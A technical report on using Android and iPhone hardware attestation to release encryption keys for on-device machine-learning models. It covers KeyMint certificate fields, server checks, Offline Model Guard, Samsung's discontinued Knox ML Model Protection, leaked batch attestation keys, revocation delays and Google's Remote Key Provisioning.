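The four fields from verifiedBootKey to verifiedBootHash form a group named RootOfTrust. "Verified" means that a full chain of trust runs from the hardware to the bootloader and every partition that Verified Boot checks, using the maker's built-in key. "SelfSigned" means the same, except that the owner supplied the key. "Unverified" means that the phone is unlocked and verifiedBootKey contains only zeros. After "Failed", the other three fields are not guaranteed to be correct. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* recommends showing the user a yellow warning for an owner's key, an orange one for an unlocked phone and a red one for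 corruption.

On phones that use the reference implementation, verifiedBootHash is a digest over all the vbmeta structures. It changes if a release changes any partition those structures describe, yet a server needs only one reference value per release, whereas IBM's verifier needed a trusted hash for every file. Google publishes a tool that computes the digest from the factory software of the Pixel 3 and later models, so anyone can produce the reference values for those phones.

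KeyMint gets the boot state and version information from the bootloader rather than by inspecting Android itself. The bootloader sends these values before Android starts, as the Android Open Source Project's *Version binding* describes, so that an attacker who controls Android cannot supply false ones. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the bootloader could still falsify them.

The extension separates a hardwareEnforced list, which comes from secure hardware, from a softwareEnforced list, which comes from Android and is only as trustworthy as the Android system that produced it. The attestation also gives the package name and signing certificate hashes of the app that may use the key. But this information comes only from Android, and it identifies an ordinary Android app.

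KeyMint also ties each key to the phone's state when it created the key. Interface notes in a copy of Android's code hosted by the e Foundation require keys to become unusable if the Verified Boot key or the lock state changes, until somebody restores the earlier state. After an update raises the phone's patch level, KeyMint upgrades each key before using it, and the phone cannot use the upgraded key if it goes back to an older release. A provider could seal a model key with such a key, so that an owner who later unlocked the phone would lose access to the model key.

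### The checks a server has to make

Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells app developers to check the certificate chain on a separate server that they trust. If the check ran on the phone, someone who had compromised Android could make it accept a bad chain. The phone's owner could do the same by replacing Android or altering the app.

The server first checks that the chain ends at a root certificate it trusts and that each certificate correctly signs the next. Phones that launched with Android 7.0 or later and passed Google's tests should have a chain that ends at a Google root, although Google did not require attestation until Android 8.0. A server now needs to trust two Google roots, because a new one began signing in February 2026 and older phones still use the old one. Checking the root matters because Android also contains a software imitation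 of attestation. It produces certificates in the same format but signs them with a key published in Android's source code, so anyone can forge them.

Next, the server checks every certificate in the chain against Google's revocation list, since a maker can mishandle an attestation key and an attacker can extract one. It then finds the attestation extension. A chain can contain several, but only the one nearest the root is trustworthy, because an attacker may have extended the chain to add the others.

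Finally, the server compares the contents with what it expects. Google leaves this policy to the developer. A checklist in A-SIT Plus' *Android Attestation Deep Dive* requires the following:

- the challenge exactly matches the one the server sent, and nobody has used it before
- deviceLocked is true and verifiedBootState is Verified
- the patch levels are recent enough
- the app's name and signing certificate are the developer's own
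- the security level is TrustedEnvironment or StrongBox

A server can also require a particular verifiedBootKey, for example to accept an organisation's own version of Android. According to the checklist, some genuine phones encode their certificates incorrectly, so a server that applies the format's rules too strictly will reject legitimate users.

If the certificate chain ends at a Google root and contains no revoked certificate, then according to Google, the developer knows that the key is stored in hardware Google believes to be secure and has the properties the certificate lists. The chain does not identify the software running in the secure world where the key is kept.

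### The secure world has no field of its own

A model provider needs that identification more than anything else in the certificate, yet all four RootOfTrust fields describe the verified boot of Android. None is a hash of the secure-world operating system, and the published schema has no such field anywhere else. (A newer field called moduleHash may look like one, but it covers a list of Android modules with their names and versions.)

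Two of the fields provide partial evidence about the secure world. A verifiedBootState of "Verified" indicates that the chain of trust from the hardware to the bootloader was intact, but it gives no hash or version for the stages in between. The verifiedBootHash could cover the secure world indirectly, because a maker can have vbmeta describe the partition that stores the secure-world operating system. The schema does not require this and has no field showing whether a maker has done so, so a provider would have to find out for each phone model. Even then, the digest would describe a copy in storage that the Android bootloader checked after the secure world was already running.

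The provider therefore has to infer the state of the secure world from the existence of a valid signature:

1. The certificate's signature is valid, so somebody used the attestation key.
2. Only secure software on the phone can use that key. On Samsung phones, for example, the attestation key is accessible only from the secure world or from Knox Vault, a separate secure processor on some models.
3. Secure boot lets only signed software run there. Samsung Knox documentation lists the secure world among the components that Samsung's boot key checks at start-up. Kannisto writes that Qualcomm chips can mix the maker's fuse settings into hardware keys, which restricts those keys to software that the maker signed.
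4. So software that the maker signed produced the certificate.

Google's design relies on KeyMint remaining in place when an owner replaces Android, so a server can still detect that a phone is unlocked, whatever version of Android it runs. KeyMint also checks the phone's serial number against data stored at the factory, even if the owner has changed the number that Android displays. This is somewhat reassuring for a provider that wants to accept customers with unusual Android systems, because an "Unverified" phone may still have a sound secure world.

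A verifier still learns less from this than from a measurement. Suppose a maker ships a secure-world operating system, T1, and later replaces it with T2 to fix a serious vulnerability. The maker has signed both, so unless it also raises the secure world's rollback counter, the phone can start either one, and either one can use the attestation key. The RootOfTrust fields can be identical for T1 and T2, whereas a TPM that had measured the secure world would have reported different register values.

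A recent Android patch level suggests a recent secure world, because a maker usually ships new secure-world software in the same update as new Android software. The Android Open Source Project presents version binding as protection against a return to old TEE software. But patch levels are dates for Android's system, vendor and boot software. To treat them as secure-world versions, the provider needs confirmation from the maker of which secure-world release went with each date, and assurance that the phone cannot combine new Android software with an older secure world.

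If the attestation key is in the separate StrongBox chip, its use shows that the chip's software is in order but reveals much less about the TrustZone operating system, where the model would run. A TEE attestation would then give a server more relevant evidence, even though Google rates the TEE as only moderately resistant to direct hardware attack and a StrongBox chip as highly resistant.

The inference fails entirely if someone has copied the attestation key out of a phone, or if a flaw in an early boot stage lets unsigned software into the secure world, and both have happened. Like measured boot, it cannot reveal a takeover after start-up.

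Delivery is a separate problem because the release sequence needs evidence that identifies the provider's trusted application, while Android key attestation identifies an Android app and certifies a key that KeyMint holds. If the key server encrypts the model key to that certified key, KeyMint will decrypt it in the secure world and return the result to the app in the normal world, where whoever controls Android can copy it. The provider could instead keep the model key inside KeyMint and use it to decrypt the weights there, but KeyMint would return the decrypted weights to the normal world too. To keep the model in the secure world, the provider needs a trusted application there and a way for that application to prove its identity, and the published schema provides neither.

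### What an iPhone tells a server

Apple designs the chip, the secure software and the main operating system of its phones, so one company vouches for the whole chain. Since the iPhone 5s in 2013, its phones have had a Secure Enclave, a separate processor area with its own operating system, sepOS. According to Apple's platform security guide, the enclave's boot ROM checks the hash and signature of sepOS before running it. If the signature is invalid, the enclave remains unusable until the chip resets. Starting with the A10 chip in 2016, the boot ROM also measures sepOS by locking its hash into a register. The hardware can bind keys to that hash, which seals them to that exact version of sepOS.

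The measurement does not reach an app developer's server. Apple introduced App Attest with iOS 14 in 2020. The Secure Enclave creates a key pair for one app on one phone, and Apple's servers certify the public key. The developer's server checks that the certificates lead to Apple's root, include a value computed from the server's challenge, and name the developer's app. The app can then sign later requests with the same key, and a counter that rises with each signature lets the server detect replayed requests. The developer can also ask Apple roughly how many keys it has recently certified for the same phone, since a high number may mean that one phone is serving many false customers.

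Apple's documented checks for App Attest include no equivalent of Android's deviceLocked, verifiedBootState or verifiedBootHash, and no hash of sepOS. Apple cautions that App Attest cannot definitively identify a phone with a compromised operating system, and recommends treating the result as one part of a risk assessment. Android attestation gives a server more information about the main operating system and lets it apply its own rules, while App Attest mostly shows that Apple was willing to certify the key.

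Neither company's scheme reports the version of the secure-world software to the server. Delivering an encrypted model is harder on an iPhone because outside developers cannot run their own programs in the Secure Enclave. A provider that releases a model key after a successful App Attest check therefore has to decrypt the weights in an ordinary app, where a compromised iOS could read them.

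## The first systems to tie model keys to attestation, 2018 to 2022

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) shipped their models without any encryption, so anyone who downloaded the app could copy them. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models protected them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores.

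The other 866 apps encrypted their models, so Sun and colleagues tested how much that helped. They tried 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to start in 29, and recovered a readable model from 18 of those (62%). Companies such as SenseTime sell one model to many app developers, and the 18 recovered models appeared in 347 apps. The researchers had deliberately kept their tools simple and blamed the 11 failures on the tools' limits. One developer had encrypted its models twice, and another had also encrypted the program code that used them. Neither precaution worked, because the phone still had to hold readable weights while the model ran.

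Some sellers' software already checked for a valid licence before decrypting the model, but app developers shipped the licence unprotected inside the app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one that 12 companies shared. Face++, which sells face-recognition models, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence for unlimited offline use. It also sold online licences, which required each device to contact the seller before using the model. These cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 authorisations. Online licences let the seller count devices but not check what software they were running.

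The researchers contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked, and five replied. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for hardware support.

It is hard to tell whether protection has improved since then. For *SoK*, a 2024 review that retested published attacks and defences, Nayan, Guo and colleagues ran the same detection tool on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, of which 48.81% had no protection, or 33.83% when each distinct model was counted once. They considered this consistent with the earlier results, but those were shares of apps, not models. Sun and colleagues had found that about 65% of models (4,254 of 6,522) were unprotected, so encryption may have become more common. However, the two samples came from different mixes of stores, and the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023 within the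 newer sample.

Nayan and colleagues also tried to recover ten encrypted models but did not obtain a complete, usable copy of any of them. Their tool did not work on some apps, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. These requirements hinder researchers who test apps in bulk, but not a customer who already uses the app.

A Google Pixel 6 phone decrypted a 1-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds, so decryption time does not explain why so many developers leave their models unencrypted. Nayan and colleagues suspected the reason was that most available protections worked with only one vendor's products. Even large companies leave models exposed. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes recovering a model from the stored files of SafetyCore, a Google service that detects sensitive images on Android phones.

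### Prototypes on Intel and Arm processors

In 2018, before these surveys, Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues proposed MLCapsule, which let customers run a company's model offline on their own computers, inside an enclave. An enclave is a protected area of memory that belongs to one program. MLCapsule used Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX).

*Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) compares what a provider has to trust in each design. SGX's trusted computing base is the enclave program and the processor, while TrustZone's includes all the software in the secure world. But phones rarely have Intel processors, so a provider could not use SGX to protect a model there.

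*Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) proposed running models in TrustZone under OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world. It assumed that the user controlled the phone's operating system and could read all of its storage and normal-world memory. Trusted applications in OP-TEE had only about 7 megabytes of memory, so the paper proposed decrypting and running a model one piece at a time. It listed remote attestation among the basic services of a TEE, but did not analyze how applications would be signed and distributed. A provider would still have needed a way to get the key to the right program on the right phone.

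### Offline Model Guard

Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues designed that missing step in *Offline Model Guard* (2020). Their example was close to this report's speech-recognition app. The vendor wanted to keep its model secret, and the user wanted to keep the recordings private.

"Offline Model Guard" keeps the model out of the secure world, because TrustZone isolates the applications there only weakly from one another, and each added application adds code that attackers can target. It uses SANCTUARY, a system published in 2019 that creates enclaves in the normal world. SANCTUARY takes one processor core from Android and uses TrustZone's memory controller to reserve a region of memory for that core alone. It then starts the core with a very small operating system and the enclave's program. Android keeps running on the other cores but cannot read the reserved region. When the enclave finishes,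 SANCTUARY clears the memory and returns the core to Android.

The exchange between phone and provider has these steps:

1. SANCTUARY copies the enclave's code into the reserved memory, locks it, and computes a hash of the contents.
2. SANCTUARY assigns the enclave its own key pair. A certificate chain connects the public key, PK, to a platform certificate that the phone's maker issued.
3. The phone produces an attestation report, which contains PK and the signed hash. One copy goes to the user through an output that Android cannot tamper with. The other goes to the provider over an encrypted connection that starts inside the enclave.
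4. The provider derives a key, K, from PK and a nonce. It encrypts the model with K and sends the encrypted model to the enclave.
5. The enclave saves the encrypted model in the phone's ordinary storage.
6. If the provider wants to let the user run the model, it sends K over a secure connection, and the enclave decrypts the model.
7. The user speaks. The secure world reads the microphone and passes the recording to the enclave without involving Android, and the enclave returns the text.

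The provider repeats steps 4 and 5 only when it updates the model. At other starts, the encrypted file is already on the phone, so the enclave needs only K.

The enclave's code can be public because it contains no secrets. It may be just a standard program for running models, which the phone's maker can distribute with its other software. The provider and the user can therefore both find out which hash to expect, so the provider can check the enclave before handing over a model, and the user can check it before speaking into the microphone.

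Offline Model Guard's attestation report includes a hash of the program that will receive the model key, which Android key attestation lacks. The report also ties delivery to that program, because the provider derives the model key, K, from the public key in the report. SANCTUARY must control the signing, because a tampered enclave could otherwise present the original enclave's hash.

The report includes a measurement of the enclave's memory, but not of the secure-world software that sets up the enclave and enforces its boundaries. The provider relies on secure boot and the maker's certificate for that software, as it would with Android's scheme.

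### Enforcing a licence and retiring an old model

The provider can enforce a licence by withholding K. If a customer pays for a year of transcription and then stops, the encrypted model stays on the phone, but the provider refuses to send K the next time the enclave starts, so the enclave cannot decrypt the model. A copied licence file would not help, because K works only for that enclave on that phone.

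The provider controls access to the model only when the enclave starts. Once the enclave has decrypted the model, it can answer any number of requests without contacting the provider. Between requests, SANCTUARY can return the core to Android while keeping the memory locked, so the model stays ready. The system can therefore be used offline, but a customer whose licence expires can keep using the model until the enclave next has to start.

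The nonce prevents the customer from going back to an old model. Suppose the provider ships version 1 and later replaces it with version 2, using a new nonce each time:

- K1 = f(PK, n1)
- K2 = f(PK, n2)

A customer who kept the encrypted file for version 1 could put it back in the phone's storage, but the provider now sends K2, which does not decrypt that file. Unlike rollback protection in a boot chain, this protection needs no counter on the phone, because the provider takes part in every start.

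This nonce is used to derive the key, whereas a nonce in ordinary attestation shows that the evidence is recent. Bayerl and colleagues do not specify the function f. PK is not secret, so the provider must keep at least one other input secret, or anyone could compute K.

Per-phone keys also affect privacy. Bayerl and colleagues list protection from tracking across sessions among the user's requirements. But a provider that stores a separate key for each enclave and checks a licence before sending it has to recognise the customer every time the enclave starts. Direct anonymous attestation was designed to prevent this kind of linking on PCs.

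### What the design assumes and how it performed

In the threat model, the adversary fully controls the normal world, including Android. Bayerl and colleagues exclude hardware attacks, such as extracting keys by physical measurement, and assume that all of SANCTUARY's defences work. Their design also depends on the integrity of the secure world, even though they criticise TrustZone's assumption that nobody can compromise the code there.

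Those exclusions suit a user who worries about malware. They suit a model provider less well, because its adversary may be the phone's owner.

The team built a working version on a HiKey 960, a development board with an eight-core Arm processor and 3 gigabytes of memory, similar to a phone of the time. They trained a small model to recognise ten spoken words, such as "yes" and "stop", and tested it on 100 one-second recordings:

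| | Accuracy | Time for all 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 75% | 379 milliseconds |
| With Offline Model Guard | 75% | 387 milliseconds |

Protection made the model about 2% slower and did not change its accuracy. The low accuracy matters little because the experiment tested only whether protection changed the results. The times exclude reading the microphone through the secure world, which requires extra switches between worlds. The switch from the enclave to the secure world takes about 0.3 milliseconds.

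However, the model took up only 49 kilobytes. Bayerl and colleagues wrote that their system had no built-in memory limit and could run Google's 80-megabyte dictation model, but they did not test a model that large. They timed only how long the model took to run, so the results do not show how long a customer would wait for attestation and the key at each start.

### Why app developers cannot install such a system

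Bayerl and colleagues used a development board because most phone makers restrict access to TrustZone, which prevented the team from setting up SANCTUARY on a retail phone. A model provider faces the same barrier. VanNostrand and colleagues describe how OP-TEE checks the signature on each trusted application and blocks any that fail. On a phone, secure boot ensures that the secure-world operating system is one the maker approved, and that system controls which applications can run. The provider can write a trusted application, but its customers' phones will run it only if the maker or one of its suppliers agrees.

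Phone makers have a security reason to be strict about which applications they allow into the secure world. VanNostrand and colleagues considered malicious trusted applications a significant threat, since users would want to install software from many companies, some of them careless or dishonest. With weak isolation inside the secure world, one bad application could endanger the others. SANCTUARY was designed to reduce that risk by keeping third-party code in the normal world, but it needs support from the secure world, so the phone maker would still have to adopt it.

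Ordinary apps can use Android's key store, which protects keys but cannot run a model, and many developers don't use even that. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) examined 490,119 Android apps. Of those whose developers reported handling sensitive user data, 56.3% did not use the phone's trusted hardware at all. Only about 5% of the apps that collected sensitive data used the strongest kind, a secure chip separate from the main processor. So even if phone makers opened the secure world to ordinary apps, many developers might not use it to protect their models.

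### Samsung's production design

Samsung controlled the secure world on its own phones, so it could offer developers model protection that they could not build themselves. Its *Knox ML Model Protection* argued that developers would find it difficult to secure models without support from the phone's platform. Samsung first published its design in March 2021 and revised it that June, according to its *About this White Paper* (2021).

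The product had four parts. An encryption tool ran on the developer's computer. On the phone, the Knox ML Service loaded and ran models, and a trusted application in TrustZone held the keys. A key server supplied those keys after the phone passed Knox Attestation, Samsung's check on the state of the device.

A provider gave the encryption tool a model and a policy file, and the tool combined them into one encrypted package. Samsung used four keys for this:

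| Key | Where it came from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Model Origin Key | A key pair: the public half came with the encryption tool, and the key server sent the private half to phones | Protected the Model Root Key |
| Model Root Key | The tool chose it at random for each package | Produced the two keys below |
| Model Decryption Key | Derived from the root key | Encrypted the model |
| Model Validation Key | Derived from the root key | Tied the policy to the model |

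To derive the last two keys, the tool used HMAC-SHA256, a hash function that also takes a secret key as an input:

- decryption key = HMAC(root key, salt, constant A)
- validation key = HMAC(root key, salt, constant B)

The salt is a random value that the tool generated for each package. Because the constants differ, someone who learned one of the two keys could not work out the other.

The tool split large models into blocks so that a phone could decrypt several at once. Each block's encryption included a check on its contents and its position in the file, so the phone would detect any block that had been altered or moved.

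The policy file listed the package name, developer key and oldest acceptable version of each app allowed to use the model. An authentication code computed with the validation key covered data that linked the policy to the model. If a customer replaced the policy with one that allowed a different app, the code no longer matched, and the trusted application refused the request.

### How a phone received and used the key

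A phone needed the private half of the Model Origin Key before it could open any package. It received this key once, during a set-up step that an app could request. Samsung imposed several conditions on the transfer:

- The phone had to pass Knox Attestation.
- Only the Knox ML Service could start the transfer.
- The key server had to prove its identity to the phone.
- The server encrypted the Model Origin Key with a second key, which had to come from the phone's own device root key.

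The last condition meant that only the phone that had attested could decrypt the reply. After the transfer, the trusted application kept the Model Origin Key. It worked with Samsung's Trusted Boot to provide a form of sealing, in which the decryption keys were available only when the phone ran trusted firmware.

Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* describes what happened when an app opened a model:

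1. The Knox ML Service checked that the policy allowed the app.
2. It asked the trusted application for the model's key.
3. The trusted application used the Model Origin Key to recover the root key, derived the Model Decryption Key, and returned it to the service.
4. The service decrypted the model and passed it to the processor that would run it.
5. The app sent inputs to the service and received results.

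According to Samsung's *Knox SDK for Model Protection deployment*, the app could choose to run the model on the main processor, the graphics processor or a specialised chip. It had this choice because the model ran outside TrustZone's secure world. The decryption key left TrustZone, and a system service then shared the decrypted model with other system services through ordinary shared memory.

Android was part of the trusted computing base. Samsung promised to protect the weights from third-party apps, a weaker guarantee than protecting them from someone who controls Android. Attestation and Trusted Boot were meant to keep out a customer who had replaced Android before start-up, but not one who compromised it later.

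Samsung acknowledged two other limits. An app on the allowed list could send the model unlimited queries and analyze the answers, so the provider had to choose those apps carefully. Parts of the model could also remain in a graphics processor's memory for some time after the app closed the model.

### One key per phone or one key for many

Both designs checked an attestation before sending a key. In Offline Model Guard, the provider made a separate key for each enclave. But Samsung's package was the same file for everyone, and a provider could put it on a public server. Every phone that could open it must have held the same private Model Origin Key, or one of a small set of shared keys.

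| | Offline Model Guard | Knox ML Model Protection |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone attests | The hash of the enclave that will run the model | The state of the phone and the identity of the Knox ML Service |
| Who releases the key | The model provider | Samsung's key server |
| Who shares the released key | Nobody: it is for one enclave and one version of the model | All phones that can open the package |
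| What a copied key would open | One phone's encrypted file | Every package made for that Model Origin Key |
| Where the weights are readable | In memory that Android cannot reach | In Android system services and the chips that run the model |
| When the phone must be online | At every start of the enclave | Once, to receive the Model Origin Key |

If 40 companies had protected their models with Samsung's tool, all for the same Model Origin Key, someone who extracted that key from a single phone could decrypt all 40 packages, including those for apps they had never installed. The same attack on Offline Model Guard, if it succeeded, would expose only one company's model.

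For that one company, though, the difference is small. Every customer's file contains the same weights, so a thief who decrypts one copy has the whole model, even if the other customers have separate keys. Per-phone keys mainly help protect the next version. The provider can refuse to send it to a suspect phone, and a key stolen from that phone will not decrypt it.

Samsung's approach was more convenient than Offline Model Guard, which, despite its name, needs a connection whenever the enclave starts. Samsung's documentation describes no contact with the key server after set-up, so an app could open its model offline.

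Samsung's design was convenient for the model provider but gave it less control. The provider did not run the key server, so it could not examine the phone's evidence, apply its own policy or turn away a customer who had stopped paying. It could decide which apps used the model, but the choice of phones was Samsung's. A provider that wanted to enforce a licence had to do so in its own app. Customers could alter the app more easily than any other part of the system, but an altered app would have needed a different signature and so would have failed the policy check.

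### Apple's Core ML encryption

Apple also encrypts models for developers who use Core ML, its software for running models on its devices. Nayan and colleagues describe Apple's scheme as similar to Samsung's, in that the model arrives encrypted and the phone decrypts it in memory before running it. They class both schemes as protection for the app's files, which makes it harder to collect models in bulk but does not protect the weights while the model is running.

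An iPhone offers less than either of the other designs to a provider that wants evidence before releasing a key. The provider can add its own App Attest check, but the Secure Enclave is closed to outside code, so the provider must still rely on iOS to protect the decrypted weights, much as Samsung's customers relied on Android.

### The end of Samsung's product

According to Samsung's *Knox ML Encryption Tool Revision*, the first version of Knox ML Model Protection supported only the Galaxy XCover Pro, a phone built for business use. The next version added a few similar phones and tablets, and required the policy to identify each allowed app by a hash of its signing certificate. Version 1.2 extended the feature to popular models such as the Galaxy S20 and S21. By January 2022, Samsung was promoting it to app developers as part of a platform with free licences, in *Protect machine learning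 models using Knox Platform for Enterprise* (2022).

Samsung discontinued Knox ML Model Protection with Android 15 and Knox 3.11, according to its notice *End of support Knox ML Model Protection*. Samsung's *Knox SDK 3.11 release notes* (2025) date that version to February 2025. Samsung withdrew the encryption tool, removed the programming interface from Android 15, and stopped supporting existing users, without giving a reason. An app that contained only a Samsung-encrypted model would have been unable to open it after the phone updated to Android 15, so its developer had to deliver the model another way.

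Most consumer apps would have lost access even if Samsung had kept the product. With the same release, Samsung restricted its Knox programming tools mainly to apps that manage a company's phones or the work area on an employee's phone. According to a table in Samsung's *Changes to Knox SDK*, other apps can use only some remote-control functions, and only on those phones or in those work areas, so a speech-recognition app sold to the public would not qualify.

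## Leaked attestation keys and the move to keys made on the device, 2019 to 2026

For years, Google supplied phone makers with the private keys that sign Android attestations, and the makers installed them on the production line. Barnes and Willden (2019) explained on Google's security blog, in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*, that makers had to do this for every phone with Android 8.0 or higher.

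### One key in 100,000 phones

To protect privacy, makers put the same attestation key, called a batch key, into many phones. A key unique to one phone would give every server that received an attestation a permanent identifier for that phone. Android's compatibility rules, which Unplugged's *Keys and Credentials* reproduces, require makers to share each key among enough phones to prevent this. One accepted method is to change the key after every 100,000 units of a product.

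A batch key's certificate identifies a phone only as one of at least 100,000, so two companies comparing their records cannot use the key to follow one customer. A maker that sells a million phones of one model might use ten keys, each shared by 100,000 phones. If somebody copies one of these keys, servers can no longer distinguish that person's false attestations from the genuine ones sent by phones that share it. The same weakness, on a larger scale, ruled out a single key for all TPMs.

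The false attestations can pass every other check until Google revokes the key and the server learns of it.

### Where the protection failed

A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes the leaks in general terms. A keybox is the package of attestation keys and certificates that a maker installs in a phone. Makers normally encrypt each package for one particular phone, so a copy is useless on any other. But the installation software often has a test mode that accepts unencrypted packages, and some makers or their suppliers used such packages outside controlled testing. Google forbids this on phones for sale, but it can't practically automate the whole check, so it relies partly on makers' assurances and on audits. Because the failure was in manufacturing, a phone's TrustZone hardware and boot chain could be sound while copies of its attestation key circulated.

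A-SIT Plus argues that not every factory-installed key should be presumed leakable, because many makers encrypted their packages properly. It also thinks leaked keys do little harm to most services. Criminals who wanted to defraud thousands of bank customers would need a steady supply of keys that Google had not yet revoked, and phishing is cheaper. Leaked keys matter most when the attacker controls the device and the service uses attestation to decide which devices to admit.

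Both conditions hold for attested key release, and a phone owner needs only one false attestation to get the weights, not a steady supply of keys.

### The revocation list

Until 2019, each attestation certificate contained the address of a revocation list. Google found this too inflexible and replaced it with one public list for all Android attestation keys, which Barnes and Willden announced that September. The list contains only keys with a problem, so a server treats any key not on it as having no known problem.

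Each entry identifies a certificate by its serial number and gives one of two statuses. "Revoked" is permanent and "suspended" is temporary. According to Android Developers, an entry can also give a reason:

- KEY_COMPROMISE, for a key that may be in the wrong hands
- CA_COMPROMISE, for a problem at the authority that issued the certificate
- SUPERSEDED, for a key that another has replaced
- SOFTWARE_FLAW, for a bug that affects the key
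- UNSPECIFIED

Google learns of leaked keys from its analysis of attestations in use, from social media and other public sites, and from security researchers. Barnes and Willden wrote in 2019 that compromised keys must be revoked immediately. Google's current policy is less strict. Every leaked key is eligible for revocation, and Google says it typically adds keys to its revocation list within several days of discovering the leak.

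The policy allows longer delays in rare cases. Google usually waits to revoke a leaked key if the affected phones can securely receive new keys first. It also considers how many phones a revocation would affect, because revoking a batch key makes attestation fail for every legitimate phone in the batch as well as for the thief. A key shared by very many phones may therefore stay valid longer after Google knows about the leak, even though false attestations are harder to spot among more genuine ones.

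"Several days" is also only part of the time for which a provider is exposed:

exposure = time until discovery + time until listing + time until the provider's server fetches the new list

The provider partly controls the third term, since Google's reply to each request sets how long a server may reuse its copy of the list. The first term has no upper limit. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that traded keys last from days to a couple of weeks once large-scale use becomes visible. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that leaked keys were still passing Android's checks in August 2026, and that Licel spots misused keys two months earlier on average. Licel sells that information, so it has an interest in making the gap look large. But the two accounts are compatible, because a key used quietly should last longer than one sold to many buyers. An attacker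 who wants a single model has good reason to use a key quietly.

### When revocation comes after the model key has gone out

Suppose 3,000 of the speech-recognition provider's customers have phones that share batch key B.

- Day 0: somebody obtains a copy of B.
- Day 5: that person uses it to attest for a phone that does not exist. Every check passes, and the key server releases the model key.
- Day 40: Google discovers the leak.
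- Day 44: Google adds B's certificate to the list.
- Day 45: the provider's server fetches the new list.

The provider has now released the model key 3,001 times based on signatures by B, and one of those releases went to a thief. The provider cannot tell which one from the signatures. If it logged the serial numbers of the certificates it accepted, it can at least identify the 3,001 releases and look for other signs of fraud, such as a suspicious payment or account.

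It has four obvious responses, and none of them recovers the weights:

1. It can refuse new releases to phones with B. This stops further thefts with that key, but the first thief doesn't need the server again.
2. It can make phones with a sealed model key attest again. The 3,000 honest phones will fail, while the thief's copy of the weights remains readable.
3. It can encrypt the same model with a new key. The thief can still decrypt the old file, which contains the same weights.
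4. It can withhold the next version of the model from phones with B. This does protect something, provided the thief has no other unrevoked key.

*Aegon* (2026), a design for recording which web content AI agents read, treats past attestations similarly. Phones sign receipts with attested keys. After Google revokes a phone's attestation key, new receipts from that phone fail verification, but receipts already verified remain valid. The designers could have cancelled old receipts too, but a model provider cannot take back weights that a thief has already obtained.

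Revoking a leaked key also hurts honest customers more than the thief. Phones with factory keys do not support key rotation, so a customer whose key Google revokes may be unable to pass the check again unless the phone's maker can securely install a replacement. The provider then has to turn that customer away, run the model for them on its own servers, or accept a phone that it cannot distinguish from a fake. If Google has only suspended the key, the provider can pause releases and wait for Google to decide.

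### Making the keys inside the phone

In response, Google stopped sending private keys to factories. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, introduced Remote Key Provisioning (RKP), an option in Android 12. His two main reasons were to let phones recover after a compromise and to tighten the supply chain for attestation keys.

Google's *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* (2026) and the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describe the process:

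1. Each phone has a unique device secret, from which its secure hardware derives a device key pair. At the factory, the maker reads out the public key and uploads it to Google. The private key stays in the phone.
2. After the customer connects the phone to the internet, KeyMint generates a supply of attestation key pairs.
3. An Android program called rkpd asks Google's provisioning server for a challenge.
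4. KeyMint puts the challenge and the new public keys into a certificate request and signs it. The signing key is the device key or one that a chain of certificates connects to it.
5. rkpd sends the request to the server. The server checks the signature against the public keys that makers have registered, then issues a certificate for each attestation key.
6. rkpd stores the certificates. When an app asks for an attestation, Android assigns it one of these keys, and KeyMint uses that key to sign.
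7. The phone repeats steps 2 to 5 when its certificates expire or its supply runs low.

A maker can certify the device keys itself instead of uploading them, but it must then pass an audit of its factory security, signing equipment and incident response plans, so Google recommends uploading. Either way, nobody has to carry a secret attestation key to the factory. The program rkpd runs in Android, outside the secure world, but cannot forge a request because it does not have the signing key. Since Android 14, Google has been able to update rkpd separately from the rest of the system, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning*.

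Bires said in 2022 that certificates would generally last up to two months. By August 2026, phones were replacing their attestation keys every 14 days. The differences from a factory key are large:

| | Factory key | RKP key |
|---|---|---|
| Where the private key comes from | Google, by way of the phone maker | The phone's own secure hardware |
| Who shares it | At least 100,000 phones, under the usual rule | Nobody: it belongs to one app on one phone |
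| How long it lasts | Permanently, unless revoked | About 14 days |
| Who loses service if Google revokes it | Every phone in the batch | One phone |

In the earlier example, Google could have revoked one phone's key without affecting the other 3,000 customers, so it would have had less reason to delay. Google can also stop issuing certificates to phones running software it knows is compromised, and the keys they already have soon expire.

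Android Developers goes further and says that leaks of attestation keys do not affect RKP. That is fair for the factory leaks, since there is no longer a shared secret to mishandle. But someone who takes over the secure world of their own phone, where KeyMint uses the key, could still sign false attestations on that phone without any leak. RKP limits how long this lasts and how many honest customers the remedy harms, but a thief needs only one successful request to get a model.

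Certificates from RKP can include a rough count of the certificates Google has issued to the phone in the past 30 days. The Android Open Source Project suggests treating a count several orders of magnitude above average as a sign of abuse. A provider could use the count to spot one phone serving many false customers, much as it could with Apple's count of recently certified keys.

### What Google learns about the phone

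RKP resembles the privacy certification authority that the TCG first proposed for PCs. That authority could link every key to a device, a drawback that Google addresses by splitting its server into separate parts.

An earlier version of the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describes how two server components divide the work. The certificate request has one part that identifies the phone and another that lists its new public attestation keys. The first component decrypts the identifying part, checks that the phone is genuine, and extracts a key for verifying the list. It passes only that key to the second component, which verifies the list and issues the certificates. The first component never receives the attestation keys, so neither component can link them to the phone.

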